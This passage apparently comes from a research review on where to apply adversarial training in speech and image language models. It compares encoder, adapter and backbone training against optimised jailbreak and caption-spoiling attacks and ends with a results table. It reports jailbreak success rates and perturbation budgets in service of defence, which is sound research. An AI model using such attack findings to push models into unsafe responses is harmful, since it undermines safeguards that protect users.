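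Results from image models support this explanation. Yin and colleagues' SafeMLLM and ProEAT both trained a backbone on top of an ordinary image encoder to refuse harmful requests, and optimised image attacks then rarely succeeded. The prerequisite therefore seems to apply to tasks that need the details of the input, but not to refusals, which only need features that separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

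The training data also differed, because Alexos et al. and Yin et al. included unperturbed examples and the failed image training did not. Adding them might have preserved more of LLaVA's quality on clean inputs, but it would not have restored information missing from the attacked features.

Smaller perturbations might explain part of the difference. A change of 4/255 to an image with a typical brightness of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 decibels. Alexos and colleagues report more than 50 decibels, so their perturbations were at most about a tenth as large relative to the signal, if that figure is right. But size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since the speech attack still got unsafe responses to 88% of requests from the larger base model. Measuring how far the attack moved the adapted features would allow a better comparison with the similarity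 of 0.53 in ordinary LLaVA.

The speech model's convolutional adapter may also have cancelled some of the drift by combining neighbouring vectors, which LLaVA's adapter cannot do. The LoRA training may have changed the encoder too and made it more robust, in which case the speech result would not be an example of training above an ordinary frozen encoder.

The main speech test stopped at 50 attack steps, before safety had levelled off in most of the models, which could have made the speech gain look larger than it was. However, Alexos and colleagues gave ordinary and adversarial training the same test, so a weak attack would not automatically favour adversarial training. The image training failed even under the weaker of its two attacks. Differences in evaluation may therefore explain some of the gap between the studies, but probably not why the speech training helped and the image training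 failed.

A developer could test these explanations by training one speech model's backbone four times, once for each combination of frozen encoder (ordinary or robust) and training target (transcripts or refusals). If refusal training works with both encoders but transcript training works only with the robust one, the target explains the difference. If both targets work with the ordinary encoder, the cause is more likely to be something about speech or the size of the perturbations.

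### The evidence for each placement

The table separates sound from images and jailbreaks from other attacks. Its rows come from studies with different models, limits and measures, so effect sizes are hard to compare across rows.

| Input and attack | Weights trained adversarially | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Audio, jailbreaks | Encoder only | No study found |
| Audio, jailbreaks | Adapter only | No study found |
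| Audio, jailbreaks | LoRA weights, location not reported | Safety rate of 71.2%, against 48.5% with ordinary safety tuning (Alexos and colleagues, larger model) |
| Audio, jailbreaks | Not specified | Harmful responses to a 12-second attack in 32.5% of cases, against 90% with ordinary reasoning training (*Rebellion*) |
| Audio, other attacks | Encoder | 38.5% of attacked everyday sounds classified correctly (*RLBind*) |
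| Audio, other attacks | Speech tokenizer, on fixed attacked recordings | Command score of 77.9 under attack, against 62.4 before this training (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Images, jailbreaks | Encoder | Toxic responses down from 573 to 217 at 16/255 (Malik and colleagues) |
| Images, jailbreaks | Adapter only | No reliable gradient-based test found |
| Images, jailbreaks | Backbone, above an ordinary encoder | Attack success down from 64.0% to 1.5% (Yin and colleagues) |
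| Images, jailbreaks | Adapter and backbone, above a frozen robust encoder | Toxic responses down from 217 to 196 at 16/255 (Malik and colleagues) |
| Images, spoiled captions | Encoder | Score up from 1.1 to 41.6 (Malik and colleagues) |
| Images, spoiled captions | Adapter and backbone, above an ordinary encoder | Score stayed near zero, with heavy loss of clean quality (Malik and colleagues) |
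| Images, spoiled captions | Adapter and backbone, above a frozen robust encoder | Score up from 41.6 to 43.5 (Malik and colleagues) |
| Images, spoiled captions | All three parts, starting with a robust encoder | Score down from 41.6 to 35.1 (Malik and colleagues), or up from 60.5 to about 63 (Wang and colleagues) |
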